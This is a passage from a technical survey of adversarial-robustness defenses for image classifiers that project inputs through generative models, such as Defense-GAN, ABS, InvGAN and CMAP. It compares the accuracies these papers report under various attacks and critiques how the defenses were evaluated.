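Morlock and Wang's *MAD-VAE* (2020) applied a related idea to MNIST. It builds on Defense-VAE, which replaces Defense-GAN's search with an encoder and a decoder trained to turn attacked digits into clean ones. One addition trains the decoder to produce images that a fixed classifier labels correctly. Another pulls the codes for images of the same digit toward a common center and pushes the centers of different digits apart. Morlock and Wang tested the defense with PGD, apparently against the classifier alone, and with the version of the overpowered attack that Ilyas and colleagues had adapted to Defense-GAN.

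| Version | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-VAE | 97.3% | 44.4% |
| With classification loss | 98.8% | 38.6% |
| With separated codes | 98.3% | 43.5% |
| With both | 98.8% | 38.9% |

All three changes made the defense more robust to PGD but slightly or substantially less robust to the attack that searched latent codes. A researcher who tested only against PGD would have reported that the defense was repaired.

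Morlock and Wang suggest that accuracy may also have dropped because the attack really changed some digits into others. They show one example, with a perturbation of length 3.82, just inside the limit of 4.0 used against Defense-GAN. They don't report how often this happened, so we can't tell how much of the drop it explains. Their two-dimensional map of the MNIST test set also shows many 4s mixed with 9s. If those classes really touch, MNIST doesn't meet the condition that classes lie more than 2δ* apart, and no arrangement of latent clusters can separate them completely.

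### Holes that a penalty on the code can't exclude

The holes that Chen and colleagues found in Defense-GAN's latent space, codes whose images belong to no class, are the same problem. Their penalty on unusual codes, which failed to exclude the holes, changed the quantity that the search minimizes to

‖G(z) − x‖² + β · MMD(z, u)

where u is a sample from a standard Gaussian and β sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two sets of samples are, in this case the numbers in z and those in u.

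The topological argument offers a likely reason for the failure. Let z₁ be the code of a 3 and z₂ the code of a 7, both drawn at random, and follow the path

z(θ) = cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂

from θ = 0° to θ = 90°. At any fixed angle, each number in z(θ) is a weighted sum of two independent Gaussian numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is again a standard Gaussian number. The path therefore consists of codes that look ordinary, and yet somewhere along it the image stops being a 3 and becomes a 7. A test for unusual codes has nothing to detect there.

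Separate clusters would make such a test more useful. In the two-cluster experiments by Jang and colleagues, the centers were 5 apart and each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.5. A code halfway between them is five standard deviations from either center, so a penalty on improbable codes could easily exclude it. Without that penalty, a search that minimizes only the distance to the input can still end up between the clusters, because a Gaussian gives every code some probability.

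The MoG-VAE defense has a cluster for each class and labels an image by the cluster its code falls in. Chen and colleagues say their attack also applies to this defense, but they tested it only on Defense-GAN and Analysis by Synthesis.

### Analysis by Synthesis: why a more expressive generator can hurt

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) avoids the path from 3 to 7 by training a separate variational autoencoder for each class. It has no ordinary classifier. For each class y, it searches for the code that minimizes

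‖G_y(z) − x‖² / σ² + ½‖z‖²

and it outputs the class with the lowest result. The constant σ sets how much the pixel error counts, and the last term keeps the code from becoming too long.

This works only if the autoencoder for 5s is bad at drawing 3s. To see why, ignore the term for the code's length and assume that the search is perfect. Let d₃ be the distance from a clean 3 to the closest image that the 3-generator can produce, and d₅ the distance to the closest one from the 5-generator. A perturbation of length r can raise d₃ by at most r and lower d₅ by at most r. To change the label from 3 to 5, an attacker therefore needs

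r ≥ (d₅ − d₃) / 2

Suppose d₃ is 2 and d₅ is 6, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 2. A more expressive pair of generators might reduce these distances to 1.5 and 4. Both generators would then reproduce the digit more closely, but the guaranteed minimum length would fall to 1.25 because the wrong generator improved more than the right one.

Chen and colleagues observed this effect when their attack on ABS needed smaller perturbations as the codes grew from 8 numbers to 32. The generator for one digit could reproduce the other digit well with 32 numbers but not with 8. The same increase made almost no difference to Defense-GAN, whose single generator has to draw every digit at either code length.

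They also tried to repair ABS by penalizing codes with low probability density, which they estimated from the training set. They set the threshold at the 90% quantile of the training values but found no significant gain in robustness. They advise limiting the generator's power, for example by choosing a code no longer than the data require, but left this for later work. Limiting the generator conflicts with the need to reproduce clean images, which was already the main difficulty on CIFAR-10.

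ABS also gives attackers a good gradient. If the searches are exact, an attacker who wants to raise the 3-generator's squared error relative to the 5-generator's can use

∇ₓ(d₃² − d₅²) = 2(G₅(z₅*) − G₃(z₃*))

where z₃* and z₅* are the codes that the two searches return. The attacker simply adds some of the best 5 to the image and subtracts some of the best 3. No one has to differentiate through either search. The same reasoning applies to *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, which replaces the separate autoencoders with one generator that takes a class label. It runs a search for every label and picks the one with the smallest combination of distance and a penalty for improbable codes.

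### InvGAN: a better starting point for the search

*Invert and Defend* instead keeps the generator and improves the search. Its method, InvGAN, trains an encoder I that estimates the latent code of an image. The training needs no real images. It draws a code z, generates G(z), and minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- The image loss compares G(z) with G(I(G(z))), the image generated from the estimated code. It ignores differences below a threshold, because forcing the pixel error all the way down leads to blurry images.
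- The code loss is the distance between z and the estimate I(G(z)).
- The realism loss comes from a discriminator that tries to distinguish the reconstructions from the original generated images.

The image loss has a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. For each image, the defense runs a single 1,000-step search from the encoder's estimate instead of using Defense-GAN's random restarts. This takes half as many gradient computations as Defense-GAN with its original settings.

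The paper includes a theorem that an encoder that works on its training codes will probably work on new ones. However, the proof relies on each new code being close to a training code. Two random codes of 128 numbers are typically about 16 apart, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

| Images | Defense | Clean | FGSM on classifier | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
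| MNIST | InvGAN | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | InvGAN | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

InvGAN was more accurate than Defense-GAN on clean images, including on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 44% to 66%. It also did better under BPDA, an attack that accounts for the projection, but worse under FGSM, which doesn't. On Fashion-MNIST, InvGAN's accuracy was only 28% under FGSM, compared with 71% under BPDA. The perturbations may have had different sizes, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, a defender has to count the more damaging attack, and by that standard InvGAN was slightly weaker than Defense-GAN on both datasets.

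*Invert and Defend* treats the intense noise that BPDA added to CIFAR-10 and CelebA images as a sign that InvGAN is hard to attack with small perturbations. The noise could equally be due to BPDA's poor gradient.

A more accurate search may even help an attacker who submits adversarial images from the generator's own range, since Defense-GAN's protection against them came from search errors. InvGAN's encoder learns to reproduce generated images, and *Invert and Defend* reports that it does so almost perfectly, so adversarial ones should get through the defense more easily, though the paper didn't test this. Chen and colleagues say their inversion attack also applies to the InvGAN defense, but report no results for it.

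### Retraining the classifier on the attack's own images

Neither a better generator nor a better search changes how the classifier labels generated images. Ilyas and colleagues tried to correct those labels directly. Their Robust Manifold Defense trains the classifier on pairs found by the overpowered attack, which are generated images that look nearly the same but get different outputs. The classifier's weights θ minimize

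μ · [max over z, z′ of 𝓛(C(G(z)), C(G(z′)))] + (1 − μ) · [average over training images of 𝓛(y, C(x))]

with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε

The first bracket is the largest disagreement that the attack can find between two close generated images. The second is the ordinary training loss, and μ balances the two. As before, ε is the size of the perturbation, and η is how far real images may lie from the generator's range. Searching over pairs of short codes is easier than searching over all pixel changes and can find weak points that are not near any training image.

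On MNIST, they used this idea to improve a classifier that had already gone through the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. They found 50 pairs with the overpowered attack, took one small training step to make the outputs in each pair agree, and then ran five more epochs (passes through the training set) of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this cycle about ten times. Using too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's artifacts and guess at random on real digits.

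The table shows accuracy on the MNIST test set under 40 steps of PGD.

| ℓ2 limit | Training by Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues described the resulting classifier as the most robust known for MNIST. They think the generated pairs push the classifier out of a local minimum. Ordinary adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images but stopped at about 90% on attacked test images, and the pairs gave the classifier new data to learn from.

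This is not really a repair of Defense-GAN, because the description of the MNIST experiment includes no projection when the classifier is in use. The lack of projection also weakens the theoretical argument for the method. Removing all close pairs with different outputs would protect a classifier that receives only reconstructions, but a classifier that receives the original pixels can mislabel an attacked image even if it labels the reconstruction correctly, and training on generated pairs cannot rule that out.

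The row for 2.5 is also suspicious. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the other two classifiers by 14 and 22 percentage points, but lowered this one's by only about one point, although it was trained with a limit of 1.5. It may really be that robust, but a larger limit that hardly helps the attacker is also one of the symptoms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule out obfuscated gradients, because the extra steps relied on the same gradients.

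Adversarial training on MNIST can produce this kind of masking. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) examined a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The classifier had a lower training loss under gradient-based ℓ2 attacks than one trained specifically against them, but stronger ℓ2 attacks showed that it was not robust. The Robust Manifold Defense was trained against ℓ2 attacks, so it may not have the same fault. A good check would combine an attack that uses no gradients with a search over latent codes near each test image. No later team seems to have published such a check, so the 96.26% figure still applies only to PGD attacks.

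For CelebA, Ilyas and colleagues retrained a classifier behind INC. Retraining reduced the share of valid pairs of generated faces with different labels from 57% to 22%, and the average KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for the two faces from 2.47 to 0.08. The classifier had become less confident about faces near the boundary. Because these figures cover only generated faces, they don't measure the defense's accuracy on attacked photographs.

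### Later defenses that search a latent space

Zhou, Liang and Chen, in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, started from a weakness of optimized projection, which returns an adversarial image unchanged if the generator can produce that image. Their defense, A-VAE, shrinks a face to 32 × 32 pixels, encodes it, samples 1,000 latent codes near the result, and keeps the generated face closest to the input. Shrinking the input removes some of the perturbation, and the generator fills in the missing detail. With larger inputs, the generated faces were more accurate but kept more of the perturbation. At 16 × 16 pixels, the generator's output didn't seem to depend on the input.

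They tested whether a recognition network could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Accuracy was 96.3% on clean pairs and 57.3% under a PGD attack that used BPDA to account for the defense, with changes of up to 8 on a scale of 255. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, since half of the pairs showed the same person. Under an attack that changed latent codes, accuracy was 66.7%, but that attack took only five steps and didn't account for the resampling.

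Larger GANs have made the search easier. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) used StyleGAN-XL on 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the search usually reached the right class, even when it started from an image of another class. That would reduce search error, but it doesn't remove adversarial images from the generator's range. *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses existing generators that take several latent codes, which add detail at successive stages. Its method needs no training specifically for defense. *CLIPure* (2025) purifies the image's representation in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, instead of reconstructing the image.

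The closest modern relative of Defense-GAN is CMAP, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*. It replaces the GAN with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can turn random noise into an image in one step. Like Defense-GAN, it searches for a code whose image matches the input. It differs in three ways:

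- The search compares local structure as well as pixel values.
- A penalty keeps the codes close to a Gaussian distribution.
- The classifier labels the images from several codes, and the defense outputs the most common label.

Zhang and colleagues report that CMAP beat the best earlier CIFAR-10 accuracies by up to 18.7 percentage points under PGD with EOT and up to 6.5 points under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. CMAP also resisted an attack they designed specifically for it well, and they conclude that adversarial images are hard to find in the latent space of a good diffusion model.

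There are two reasons for caution. First, a consistency model's code has as many numbers as the image, so it doesn't remove perturbations by having fewer dimensions, as a GAN with a short code does. The protection has to come from the penalty, the limited search and the vote. Zhang and colleagues added the penalty because they found that attacked images lead to a different distribution of codes, which can bring the adversarial noise back. This penalty resembles the one that failed to exclude holes in Defense-GAN. Second, they support the method with measurements showing that generated images are, as a group, closer to clean images than adversarial images are, but this doesn't rule out individual generated images that fool the classifier.

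The other reason is that only CMAP's inventors seem to have published an attack designed for it. Later tests can change a defense's measured accuracy considerably, as they did for diffusion purifiers. DiffPure's inventors used approximate gradients and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through the same kind of purifier, judged each attacked image over 50 purification runs, and measured 42.8% accuracy. *TARO* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes instead of limiting the change to each pixel. TARO's defense, which optimizes the image with a diffusion model at test time, was substantially more robust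 to that attack.
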